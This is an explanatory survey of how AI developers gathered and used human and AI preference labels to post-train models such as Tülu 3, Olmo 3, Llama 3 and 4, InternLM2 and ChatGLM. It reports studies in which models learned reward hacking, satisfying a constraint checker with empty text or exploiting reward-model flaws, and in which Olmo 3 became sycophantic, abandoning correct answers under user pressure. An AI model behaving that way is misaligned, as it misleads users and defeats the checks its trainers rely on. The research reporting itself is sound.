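Ai2 ran two tests that involved human-labelled data. In one, it trained the 8B model on HelpSteer2 as published and got a lower average score than with its own best mixture. This is weak evidence about who should do the labelling, because HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 items and the Tülu mixture has 271,409.

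The other test looks more relevant. Ai2 took the prompts from HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref (its own earlier preference dataset) and used its pipeline to generate new answers and labels. Models trained on the regenerated sets did better than models trained on the originals, but the new answers came from newer and often stronger models. Results for UltraFeedback also improved, although its original labels came from GPT-4, so replacing human labels can't explain the whole gain. Finding out whether human or AI labels are better would require keeping the answers fixed and changing only the labels.

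Ai2 did pay for human preference judgements once, to build a new test called HREF. It collected four judgements on each pair of answers, drawn from 16 models, and looked for the automatic scoring method that best matched the majority. The chosen method, which mostly used Llama 3.1 70B as judge, agreed with people 69.4% of the time, while people agreed with one another 67% of the time. This is some support for using AI judges, but Ai2 picked the method by its agreement on these same judgements, which inflates the result. For most types of task the judge also saw an answer written by a person, whereas GPT-4o rated the Tülu pairs without one.

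### Experiments on the mixture

Ai2 also had to choose a training method. On an early version of the model, ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the average score from 55.7 to 55.2. A variant that divides each answer's score by its length, so that long answers have less of a built-in advantage, raised the average to 57.3. Training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning against it gave slightly lower results, and each run took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO.

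The team then found that adding pairs with new prompts improved performance, but making more pairs from existing prompts did not. UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, so Ai2 could build sets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs from the same 64,000 prompts. The largest set performed about as well as the smallest, and slightly worse on some tests of mathematics and reading. A developer that reports four times as many pairs as another may therefore have no more useful data if the pairs share their prompts.

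Ai2 compared three sets of answers to the same prompts: one written entirely by other models, one in which an answer to each prompt always came from the 8B Tülu model after SFT, and a blend of the two. Including the model's own (on-policy) answers raised the average score. In a test with 100,000 prompts of each kind, prompts the model had not seen in SFT worked slightly better than prompts it had, though the best mixture included both.

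Adding further datasets made less difference. Ai2 reported averages between 60.84 and 62.27 for combinations of the base data with one or more additions. The best combination left out the constraint prompts written by GPT-4o. Adding them lowered the average to 61.99, but Ai2 kept them for the 8B model because they improved its score on IFEval, which tests this kind of checkable instruction. Similar sets for mathematics and code did not improve scores on the tests they targeted, and Ai2 dropped them. The final mixture therefore reflects the 12 tests as well as GPT-4o's judgements.

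One experiment gave a direct check on label quality. Ai2 generated more than 66,000 preference pairs from prompts with added constraints and used a program to check whether the chosen answers obeyed them. Only about 26,000 did, so in roughly 60% of the pairs, the answer GPT-4o rated highest broke an instruction in the prompt. That answer may still have been better than the rejected one, which is all a preference label indicates. Training on the 26,000 verified pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point and slightly lowered the average score, so Ai2 used unverified pairs.

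The whole DPO stage raised the 8B model's average from 60.6 to 64.7 and the 70B model's from 72.6 to 76.2. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, from 12.4 to 33.5 for the 8B model. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to judge which answer is better, so a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences has an advantage. Safety scores fell from 93.1 to 87.2 for the 8B model and from 94.4 to 89.0 for the 70B model.

### An outside audit of the Tülu data

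Because the pairs are public, other researchers could compare them with rival datasets. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five open preference datasets by training the same models on each with the same settings. The table gives averages over 14 tests for two of the models, both of which had already been through SFT on Ai2's data.

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
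| --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

The Tülu data ranked first for both models. Training on HelpSteer, which has human ratings, barely improved on SFT alone. Djuhera and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset's small size, and also found that 35% of its prompts were of average quality or worse.

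Djuhera and colleagues then used a separate reward model to score the chosen and rejected answers in individual pairs. In the Tülu, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer data, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They conclude that many labels are wrong or arbitrary. Some surely are, as the example with the quarter-point gap suggests. But reward models also make mistakes. Even Nvidia's best ones got roughly a fifth of the items wrong on tests with known right answers, so 70–80% agreement may be about the most one could expect from good labels. Human and AI labels did about equally well on this check.

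The audit used models at every step. Llama 3.3 70B graded the prompts and sorted them by topic, and a reward model based on Llama 3 checked the order of the answers. A second reward model gave broadly similar results, but no people reread a sample. Djuhera and colleagues then combined selected pairs from all five sets into UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than the Tülu data and gives better results on the main tests.

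### What verifiable rewards took over

Tülu 3's last training stage rewards the model based on a program's check of each answer, not on human or AI preferences. The model gets 10 points for an answer that passes and none otherwise. As in RLHF, a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its starting point. Ai2 used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 7,500 harder ones from MATH, and 14,973 requests with checkable constraints.

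Training with verifiable rewards raised the 8B model's scores from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH and from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval, but barely changed its overall average. The 70B model improved less. The effect was clearest in the 405B model, for which Ai2 used the MATH problems alone. Preference training had lowered its MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and verifiable rewards then raised it to 67.3.

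Ai2 also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward, but the combination did worse on GSM8K and gave noisier results overall than the verifiable reward alone. However, when Ai2 weakened the penalty for drift on the constraint prompts, the model learned to satisfy the checker with text that had no meaningful content. The checker could count paragraphs but not judge their quality, so Ai2 still relied on preference data for that.

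### OLMo 2 and OLMo 3

Ai2 trains the base models for OLMo itself instead of starting from Meta's. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes much the same post-training as Tülu 3. The same version of GPT-4o rated answers on the same four aspects, and the developers then trained with verifiable rewards on GSM8K, MATH and constraint prompts. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they added two more rounds, on GSM8K and then on MATH.

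*Olmo 3* (2025) uses the preference stage to improve its reasoning model's capabilities beyond what SFT can do. Earlier work had treated this stage mainly as a way to bring a model closer to human values and preferences. Ai2's method, called delta learning, is based on the idea that the model learns from the difference in quality between the two answers, so even a mediocre chosen answer can be useful if the rejected one is clearly worse. Ai2 took answers that were no longer good enough to teach the model anything on their own and paired them with worse ones.

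*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter assistant, which does not reason at length before it answers. GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the pairs, with answers from a pool of 23 open models. A further 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations. In the remaining 125,000, the chosen answer always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size. The labels for these pairs, nearly half of the total, were therefore based only on which model was bigger, and no human or AI judge compared the answers.

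This is cheap, and it avoids a judge's errors, but it has a systematic problem of its own. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a superficial feature such as the use of bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's answers that have the feature and $p_r$ the share of the smaller model's. If the two models answer independently, someone who looks only at this feature can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

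$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, finds the chosen answer 75% of the time. A model in training can take the same shortcut and learn to write bullet points instead of better answers. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap between them stays the same. When a judge compares answers from many models, the model that uses more bullet points sometimes loses, which weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it if stronger models also tend to use more bullet points.

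Curci and colleagues tested fixed model pairs on the preference data for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has 1 billion parameters. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with pairs from two fixed models, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. The original data, with many models and an AI judge, raised the average on four tests by 4.80 points. The fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several choices of pair. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the missing improvement for most of the models they trained. This is evidence against using a single pair alone, at least for small models. Olmo 3 combined such pairs with judged ones, and according to Curci and colleagues, its developers had found the two kinds complementary.

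Blank and colleagues found that DPO made Olmo 3 more likely to give up correct answers when a user objected. They asked models factual questions that every model in the study could answer, then objected to the correct answer with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. The later training with verifiable rewards left the rate about the same. To find the cause, they retrained the model on parts of the preference data. The pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less than half of the increase, while the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate to 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

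Their explanation is that Qwen3-32B gives in to such pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and a model trained with DPO learns whatever distinguishes the two. Across 15 retrained models, the ratio between the two source models' rates predicted much of the variation in the trained model's rate. Yet someone could read every pair without noticing the problem. Only 11 of the 260,000 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and in none of them does the model wrongly back down. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples barely helped.

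Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment on Tülu 3. Its original preference data, all from many models, had slightly lowered the rate of giving in. New answers to the same prompts from the two Qwen models more than doubled it. Lambert and colleagues had listed the 22 models in the pool, but the Tülu data do not specify which model wrote each answer, so Blank and colleagues could not work out how prone the models that wrote the original answers were to giving in.

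## Meta's long Llama 3 report and short Llama 4 announcement

Meta trained its own assistants from the same base models that Ai2 used for Tülu 3, but relied far more on human judgements than Ai2 did. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published in July 2024, describes how Meta trained these assistants, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It is the fullest account of a private annotation campaign from these years, although it omits the campaign's size.

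### From a comparison to a trained model

Annotators chatted with Meta's models and saw answers from two different models for each message they wrote. Meta deployed several models at once, trained on different mixtures of data, so one might be stronger at code than another. The annotator picked the better answer and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better.

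Meta then encouraged annotators to improve the answer they had picked, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to fix. Some records therefore contain three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. The edited answer is closer to what the annotator wanted than the chosen one, which may still be poor.

Llama 2's reward model was trained to put a wider gap between two answers' scores when the annotator's preference was stronger. Meta dropped this rule for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew. Instead, Meta used the strength ratings to filter the data, training only on pairs where the annotator had called one answer "better" or "significantly better". This removed the closest calls, on which the Llama 2 reward model had done barely better than chance.

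Meta trained a reward model on the surviving comparisons and used it mainly to choose examples for SFT. For each prompt from the annotation work, Meta drew between 10 and 30 new answers from its latest model. The reward model picked the best one, and the next model was trained to imitate it. This procedure, called rejection sampling, lets one human comparison influence many answers that no annotator read.

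Meta applied DPO after SFT and ran the whole cycle six times, collecting new comparisons from improved models each time. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons but used mainly the latest batches for DPO, because these were closest to on-policy. Older comparisons presumably still helped the reward model, which has to score many kinds of answers.

Meta also tried reinforcement learning against the reward model, and found that DPO needed less computing for large models and gave better results, especially on the instruction-following test IFEval. But DPO needed two repairs:

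- Every answer contains the same formatting markers, such as the one that ends a message. Because they occur in both the chosen and the rejected answer, DPO pulls them in both directions. Meta thought this was why its models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly, and it excluded the markers from the calculation.
- DPO considers only the gap between the two answers, so training can widen the gap while making both less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Meta added a second penalty, with a weight of 0.2, that grows when the chosen answer becomes less probable.

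### What the annotators compared

Meta published this breakdown of its human preference data:

| Type of data | Turns per dialogue | Tokens in prompt | Tokens in response | Tokens per example | Share of comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General English | 4.1 | 36.4 | 271.2 | 1,000.4 | 81.99% |
| Coding | 3.2 | 113.8 | 462.9 | 1,621.0 | 6.93% |
| Reasoning and tools | 1.6 | 46.6 | 129.9 | 707.7 | 5.89% |
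| Multilingual | 1.8 | 77.1 | 420.9 | 1,299.4 | 5.19% |
| All | 3.8 | 44.5 | 284.0 | 1,041.6 | 100% |

Much of a typical example is earlier conversation, since the latest prompt and response average about 330 tokens out of 1,042. Prompts and responses were longer on average than for Llama 2, which Meta takes as a sign of harder tasks. As the models improved, Meta asked annotators for more complex prompts in areas where the models lagged.

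"General English" includes factual questions, requests with precise instructions, and tests of whether a model sticks to a role. For the role tests, annotators wrote standing instructions for the model and then checked whether it obeyed them over a whole conversation. In Meta's example, the model is a cheerful meal planner for a family with three teenagers and two preschoolers, and it must ask for approval before it writes a grocery list.

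Code made up 14.89% of the SFT examples, and reasoning and tools made up 21.19%. Together they accounted for about 36%, compared with 13% of the preference comparisons. These shares are only roughly comparable because the two tables count different units, but they suggest that human preferences mostly shaped ordinary English conversation, while Llama 3 learned code and reasoning more from model-written examples.

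### One dialogue, from turns to training examples

Suppose an annotator asks for a chickpea curry recipe for two, then a version without coconut milk, then quantities for eight people, and finally a shopping list. That makes four turns, close to the average for general English. Meta split each dialogue into separate examples, one per turn. Assume that the conversation continues from the answer she preferred, as Meta says it did in its tool-use work. Her verdicts here are invented.

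| Turn | Earlier conversation included | Verdict | What reaches preference training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | Better | One pair |
| 2 | Turn 1 | Slightly better | Nothing |
| 3 | Turns 1 and 2 | Significantly better, and she corrects a quantity in the chosen answer | Three ranked answers |
| 4 | Turns 1 to 3 | Marginally better | Nothing |

The four judgements produced two training examples. The third turn provides more comparisons than the first, because three ranked answers contain three ordered pairs: edited over chosen, edited over rejected, and chosen over rejected. Meta gave the reward model all three answers at once, in random order, which was faster than scoring them separately and no less accurate. DPO trains on pairs, and Meta does not explain which pairs it took from a group of three.

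The second and fourth turns still have some use. The chosen answer from turn 2 is part of the conversation in turn 3. Meta could also use all four prompts for rejection sampling, with answers from a newer model. If Meta collected this dialogue in its first round, the two remaining examples would have stayed in the reward model's training data through all six rounds, but would probably have been dropped from the DPO data after the first.

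### Expert models and work for which Meta did not use people

Meta built separate models to answer coding and foreign-language prompts, and its only stated reason is to collect higher-quality annotations. It probably also did so because comparing poor answers is less informative. If two models both write broken code, the annotator's choice between them reveals little about good code, and fixing the better answer may mean rewriting it.

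To make the code expert, Meta copied the main model partway through pre-training and continued training the copy on a trillion tokens, over 85% of them code. It then put the copy through SFT and DPO, mostly on code. The multilingual expert also branched off the main run, and its continued training used a mix that was 90% multilingual because the main model's training text was overwhelmingly English. Annotators worked with the multilingual expert until the main model had finished pre-training. Since both experts branched off the main model, their answers still came from models closely related to the one being trained.

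For tool use, such as web search or running Python code, Meta relied on human annotators more than usual. A model may send several messages in response to one request, such as a search query and then an answer based on the results, so annotators compared two versions of each message. If both had major problems, they edited one. The chosen or edited message became part of the conversation before the next comparison. Annotators could not rate or change what the tool returned. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples so that annotators would have less to correct. As the model improved, Meta gave annotators harder tasks, from single requests up to multi-step data analysis.

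Long documents were the clearest case where Meta considered human annotation impractical, because reading them is tedious and slow. Llama 3.1 can take in 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Instead of relying on people, Meta had earlier Llama models write questions and answers about 8,000-token chunks of long documents, and used the whole document as context in training. These synthetic examples made up about 0.1% of the SFT data. Meta used only short conversations in DPO and found that this did not hurt long-document performance.

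Meta says intensive human annotation could in theory have fixed the models' coding errors, but synthetic data was cheaper, easier to produce in bulk, and not limited by the annotators' expertise. Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for SFT. About a million came from a loop in which Llama 3 wrote a programming problem, a solution and tests, ran the tests, and revised whatever failed. Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. The checks mattered because training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own unchecked output had not helped, and sometimes made it worse.

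Meta's approach to safety was closer to its general method. People working for outside vendors produced most of the safety data, but Meta found errors and inconsistencies in it, particularly where the policies were subtle. It built AI-assisted tools to check the annotators' work and wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals. While preparing data for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that flags unsafe messages, Meta found that human labels of users' prompts were slightly better than Llama 3's, especially in borderline cases. This finding is about classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, a judgment that is easier to check than a preference between two answers.

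The way Meta cleaned its SFT data also gives an indirect comparison of human and AI judgement. Meta scored examples with the reward model, which had learned from human comparisons, and by asking a Llama 3 model to rate them on a short scale. The two scores often disagreed. Meta kept any example that either method rated highly, because this recovered the most good examples in an internal test. It did not publish how often each method was right, so it is unclear which was closer to human judgement.

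### What Llama 3's account leaves out

The most important omission is the number of comparisons. Meta's table gives only shares of an unknown total. If Meta had collected 1.4 million comparisons, as it reported for Llama 2, the multilingual share would be about 74,000, or some 10,500 for each of the seven supported languages other than English. With a tenth as many, there would be about 1,000 per language. Meta's remark about the effect of more data is only weak evidence that the total exceeded Llama 2's.

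Meta's account of post-training also omits the number of annotators, their pay and their location. Meta describes those who supplied multilingual SFT data as linguists and native speakers. It says staff reviewed the preference data and gave annotators feedback, but it does not reproduce the annotators' instructions. It does not report how often annotators agreed with each other or how often the reward model predicted their choices. For Llama 2, Meta had published the reward model figure, broken down by strength of preference.

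The account is more useful on three points from the checklist. Meta gives the rating scale and the rule for discarding data, though not the share of comparisons it removed. It also says its own models wrote the answers, without identifying the versions. A researcher could therefore copy the design of the campaign but not estimate its cost or judge how consistent the labels were before the filter removed the weak preferences.

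### Llama 4: a smaller place for preference training

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 in a blog post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. The post covers post-training in a few paragraphs.

A paper with almost the same title, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), is an independent summary of public material. It is easy to mistake for the missing technical report, but it carries a notice that it is not an official Meta publication.

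Llama 4's post-training had three stages: light SFT, online reinforcement learning, and light DPO. Meta found that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too tightly, which lowered accuracy, mostly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to choose among, so a model that already answers in much the same way each time has less to learn from. DPO, the main use of preference pairs in all six rounds of Llama 3, became a final step to fix what Meta calls "corner cases related to model response quality".

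The announcement says that Meta used Llama models as judges to tag training data as easy or hard, then removed more than half of the data as too easy before SFT. For Behemoth, it removed 95% of the SFT data. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a summary in the newsletter The Batch, notes that Meta did not name the judges. The announcement doesn't say that these models chose between answers, so it isn't evidence that Meta replaced human preference labels with AI ones.

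During reinforcement learning, Meta continually filtered the prompts to keep those of medium or high difficulty. For Behemoth, it measured how often the model succeeded over several attempts and dropped prompts with "zero advantage", meaning that no attempt did better or worse than expected. If a model solves a problem in every attempt or in none, there is no better attempt to reinforce. Counting successes requires a way to tell success from failure, so at least part of the reward probably came from automatic checks. Meta does not say whether a reward model trained on human comparisons supplied the rest.

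Human preferences could have entered Llama 4 through such a reward model, through the DPO pairs, or both. The announcement does not specify the number of comparisons, the annotators, the rating scales or who labelled the DPO pairs. The model card, as reproduced in Microsoft's catalogue entry *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, gives more detail on the pre-training data. It lists 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, from public and licensed data and from Meta's own services, including public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores companies on disclosure, draws a similar list from the card.

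### The Maverick variant on the Arena leaderboard

Meta advertised Maverick with a rating of 1417 on LMArena, the leaderboard built from Chatbot Arena votes. These ratings use the same logistic formula as a reward model but a different scale, on which a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. In the announcement, Meta credited the rating to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was not the version people could download.

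Critics accused Meta of manipulating its test results. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference. Fortune (2026) quotes a former Meta AI executive who said at the time that claims of training on test sets were "simply not true". That denial does not address the customised Arena entry, because Arena has no fixed test set and visitors bring their own questions. A developer can raise its rating by training a model to write in the way voters like, without seeing their questions.

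Meta had already concluded from its human evaluations of Llama 3 that an answer's tone, structure and length heavily influenced the results. Annotators in those evaluations compared the 405-billion-parameter model with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 7,000 prompts, which Meta kept from the staff who built its models. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Llama 4*, listed personality, size and architecture among the things Meta had changed substantially in the new models.

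The strongest objection to the Arena entry is about labelling, since training a model on what people prefer is the ordinary purpose of preference data. Meta did use the words "experimental chat version" in the announcement, but a reader comparing models would naturally take 1417 as the rating of the Maverick that Meta released. The entry is evidence that Meta could tune a model for human voters in 2025, but the announcement doesn't explain how Meta made the experimental version, or whether it used comparisons from annotators, Arena votes or an AI judge.

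### The Muse models of 2026

In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama 4 in its own assistant with Muse Spark, the first of a new family. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), over 1,000 physicians helped curate training data to make the model's answers on health more factual and complete. Meta did not give a headcount for Llama 3's annotators. But "curate" could mean writing answers, comparing them, drawing up grading criteria or only selecting material, so the physicians cannot be counted as preference annotators.

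The same post describes reinforcement learning that maximises correctness while penalising long reasoning. It does not mention preference comparisons, a reward model or DPO. A model for general conversation almost certainly needs some signal beyond correctness, which the post doesn't identify, because some requests, such as help wording an apology, have no correct answer to check.

Meta also published two long documents on these models, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* in April and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) in July. Both are organised around tests of the finished models, on topics from biological weapons to sycophancy, and neither has a chapter on how Meta trained them.

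Some of Muse Spark's preferences may have come from other companies. Durán, in Capital Brief, relays a Bloomberg report that Meta trained the model with the help of open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google. If Meta used their answers as training examples, the choices of those companies' annotators and AI judges would have influenced Muse Spark to some extent. The account is second-hand, though, and Durán does not say what Meta used the models for.

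Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released for download in August 2026, learned partly from Muse Spark. According to Verdict, Meta trained it first to reproduce Muse Spark's output probabilities, then on longer and more complex tasks, and finally with SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model corrects answers the smaller one has written. Any preferences Muse Spark had learned from human labels could pass to Glimmer this way without new human comparisons.

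Glimmer's model card, in the copy on Interfaze's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, says that "external vendor networks and Meta personnel" curated and enriched the training data. Companies usually hire annotators through vendor networks, so people probably did some of this work. But the phrase covers the training data as a whole, so it could refer to contractors who cleaned up image captions or to contractors who compared two answers.

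## Reports from Chinese developers, from InternLM2 to DeepSeek-V4

Chinese developers publish long reports on models that anyone can download. Developers elsewhere use those models in their own post-training, as Nvidia and Ai2 did with Alibaba's Qwen.

In 2024 several Chinese developers described how their annotators worked. Two of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhipu AI, also reported the total amount of data used to train their reward models.

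### InternLM2: one reward model for conflicting preferences

The Shanghai AI Laboratory trained the reward model for its InternLM2 assistants on up to 2.4 million preference pairs, according to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024). The pairs cover dialogue, article writing, poetry, summarising, code, mathematics and formatted output. The laboratory reduced every judgement to chosen and rejected, so the reward model's training labels did not include the strength of each preference.

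That total is probably far higher than the number of judgements people made for the laboratory. In *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, professional annotators each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day. If each comparison yields three ordered pairs, 2.4 million pairs would take 20,000 working days at that rate, or roughly 80 people for a year. Simple comparisons go faster, and a large laboratory could afford the work, but public datasets or automatic methods probably supplied much of the total. The laboratory doesn't give the sources of the pairs or the share that people judged.

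The laboratory's main innovation addresses conflicting labels. If a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, an annotator judging helpfulness may prefer a detailed answer, while one judging harmlessness may prefer a vaguer one. A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot match both preferences. Meta had dealt with this in Llama 2 by training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, but each extra reward model requires more computation and slows training.

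InternLM2 uses a single conditional reward model, which scores answers according to a short instruction, given as a system prompt, that specifies which kind of preference applies. In the cleaning example, the detailed answer might score 2 and the vague one 0 under the helpfulness instruction, while under the harmlessness instruction they might score 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning, the laboratory adds the instruction for the prompt's domain just before scoring, and the instruction is not given to the assistant. A person or program therefore has to sort prompts into domains first. The laboratory does not explain how it treated prompts that belong to two domains.

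It also changed the penalty that trains the reward model. Where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, the penalty is

$$L = -\left(1 - 2\max\left(0,\, P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^{2} \log P$$

The part after the bracket is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. The bracket shrinks it when the model already ranks the pair correctly, and equals 1 when the model gets the pair wrong. In the goldfish example, the reward model gave the first poem a probability of 0.73. If the annotator picked that poem, the usual penalty of 0.31 falls to 0.09. If she picked the other, the penalty stays at 1.31. This is meant to stop large numbers of easy pairs from dominating training.

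The formula gives relatively more weight to annotators' close calls and mistakes, because these are among the pairs that are hard for a reward model. The laboratory does not discuss this drawback. For Llama 3, Meta instead trained only on pairs where the annotator had a clear preference.

A second term in the penalty keeps every score between −5 and 5. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so without this limit one reward model's scores could be far higher than the next one's, and the laboratory would have to readjust its reinforcement learning for each new reward model.

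### Fresh labels for InternLM2

InternLM2's developers also had to deal with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward model. They ran three rounds of reinforcement learning and repaired the reward model between rounds, using both a fast method and a slow one.

On the fast route, the developers looked for a trick the model had learned, then built pairs that clearly showed it from answers written early and late in the same round. Adding 20 to 100 of these pairs was enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding the trick. Once the developers had identified the trick, they already knew which answer should lose, so this step seems not to have needed annotators.

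On the slow route, professional annotators compared answers from the SFT model and from early and late stages of reinforcement learning. Labelling these on-policy data took so long that judgements on a round's answers might not arrive in time for that round, so each round started with the human preferences the laboratory had already collected from earlier models. The fast route produced thousands of pairs over three rounds, but the report gives no figure for the slow route.

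Preference training barely changed InternLM2's scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The 20-billion-parameter model scored 66.5 before and after, and the 7-billion-parameter model went from 63.8 to 63.7.

### ChatGLM's 221,866 comparisons

Zhipu AI, a Beijing company with roots at Tsinghua University, runs the ChatGLM assistant. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes the human preference data behind it, with a focus on Chinese. The team trained the reward model on 221,866 comparisons. Conversations averaged 2.4 turns, compared with 3.8 in Meta's data for Llama 3. At the Cheems annotators' rate, labeling the whole set would take about 1,850 working days, or a year's work for seven to eight people. A company of Zhipu's size could easily have commissioned that.

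Before anyone compared answers, Zhipu filtered the prompts. It categorised the possible purposes of a prompt and made sure each category had enough examples. A classifier then scored whether the intention was clear, whether the meaning was clear, and whether a model could answer. A request for a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget of under 5,000 passed, while the bare words "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" and a question about tomorrow's winning lottery number did not. The filter saved annotators' time, but it excluded prompts where the best answer is to ask what the user means or to admit ignorance, so the reward model had to generalise to those from other examples.

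Annotators saw one prompt and two answers and picked the one they preferred overall, bearing two criteria in mind:

- Helpfulness covers whether the answer meets every requirement, whether it is accurate and valuable, and whether it is logically consistent. Poor grammar or an unexpected mixture of Chinese and English counts against an answer here.
- Safety covers harmful or toxic content, and also content that could provoke controversy. This is a wide criterion, since a factual answer on a disputed subject might fail it.

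Hou and colleagues accept that the final choice is subjective. They found that detailed criteria made annotators more consistent, but they give no agreement figure. Their description of the data collection omits the number of annotators, their backgrounds and their pay. They also describe the source of the answers inconsistently, attributing both to Zhipu's SFT model in the introduction but mentioning various chat models and sampling strategies in the detailed account.

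After annotation, Zhipu removed ties and circular preferences, which no set of scores can reproduce. A circular preference requires at least three answers to the same prompt, so annotators must have made several comparisons for some prompts. Zhipu does not report what share it removed.

### Correcting for length

Zhipu, like Nvidia, wanted to keep its reward model from rewarding length for its own sake. It adjusted its preference data with a method Hou and colleagues call bucket-based length balancing. It put pairs with similar differences in token count between the two answers into the same bucket. Within each bucket, it then balanced the number of pairs in which the longer answer won against the number in which it lost.

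Suppose one bucket holds 1,000 pairs whose answers differ by 100 to 150 tokens, and the longer answer won in 640 of them. A reward model that looked only at length would get 64% of these right. If Zhipu dropped 280 of the 640, leaving 360 pairs of each kind, the same shortcut would be right half the time and teach the model nothing. Narrower buckets work better, because in a wide one the longer answers might still win mostly where the difference is greatest. (Hou and colleagues do not specify whether they dropped pairs or evened up the numbers in another way.)

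The method doesn't separate longer answers that won through padding from those that won because they were complete, so it may discard good judgements along with biased ones. Its advantage over written instructions, such as Nvidia's for HelpSteer3, is that it works on what annotators actually chose.

After this correction, the reward model still gave systematically different scores to different kinds of task, so a reward of 3 might be poor for a poem and excellent for a mathematics problem. Zhipu therefore subtracted the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt from each answer's reward. In a hypothetical example, a poem that scores 3 when its reference scores 3.5 earns −0.5, while a mathematics solution that scores 1 when its reference scores 0 earns 1. Zhipu also dropped prompts for which the model's answers all received similar rewards, since there was little to learn from choosing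 among them.

The trained ChatGLM won on average 15% more often than the SFT version in Chinese alignment tasks.

### Other ways to collect human judgements

Comparing two answers was only one of the methods Chinese developers used.

China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, wanted to give TeleChat's annotators an easier task than ranking, so it had them label each answer good, medium or bad, according to the *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024). It then derived the ranking from the labels. Four answers labeled good, medium, medium and bad, for example, make five usable pairs, since the two medium answers tie. China Telecom required a wider gap in reward between answers whose labels were further apart, much as Meta had done for Llama 2. But annotators cannot record a preference between two good answers, which is the comparison that matters most once a model is strong.

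In the *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), the Beijing start-up Baichuan describes sending each prompt to annotators who specialised in its type and asking them to rank several answers. It first used a reward model or an AI judge to assemble answers of clearly different quality. If even the best answer fell short, annotators corrected it, so one task produced both a ranking and an example for SFT. Baichuan also had people list the typical defects in a sample of data, then used a model to find and correct the same defects in the rest. Baichuan considered it unrealistic to expect annotators to write good answers every time for tasks that need expertise or creativity.

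ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also collected preference data for Seed1.5-VL, a model that handles images as well as text. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), annotators compared several answers on a five-point scale and picked the one that needed the least editing. Before annotation, ByteDance removed answers that were too similar to one another and balanced their lengths, whereas Zhipu did so afterwards. ByteDance also had its latest reward model rank the answers in advance, and showed annotators this ranking as a starting point.

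ByteDance says the advance ranking made annotation faster and the judgements more consistent and objective. The gain in speed is easy to believe, but the judgements could be more consistent simply because annotators started from the same suggested ranking, even if that ranking was wrong. Such labels partly reflect the reward model's own ranking, yet the next reward model learns them as human preferences. ByteDance also added synthetic pairs for image captions to discourage the model from describing things that are not in the picture.

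### How consistent such labels can be

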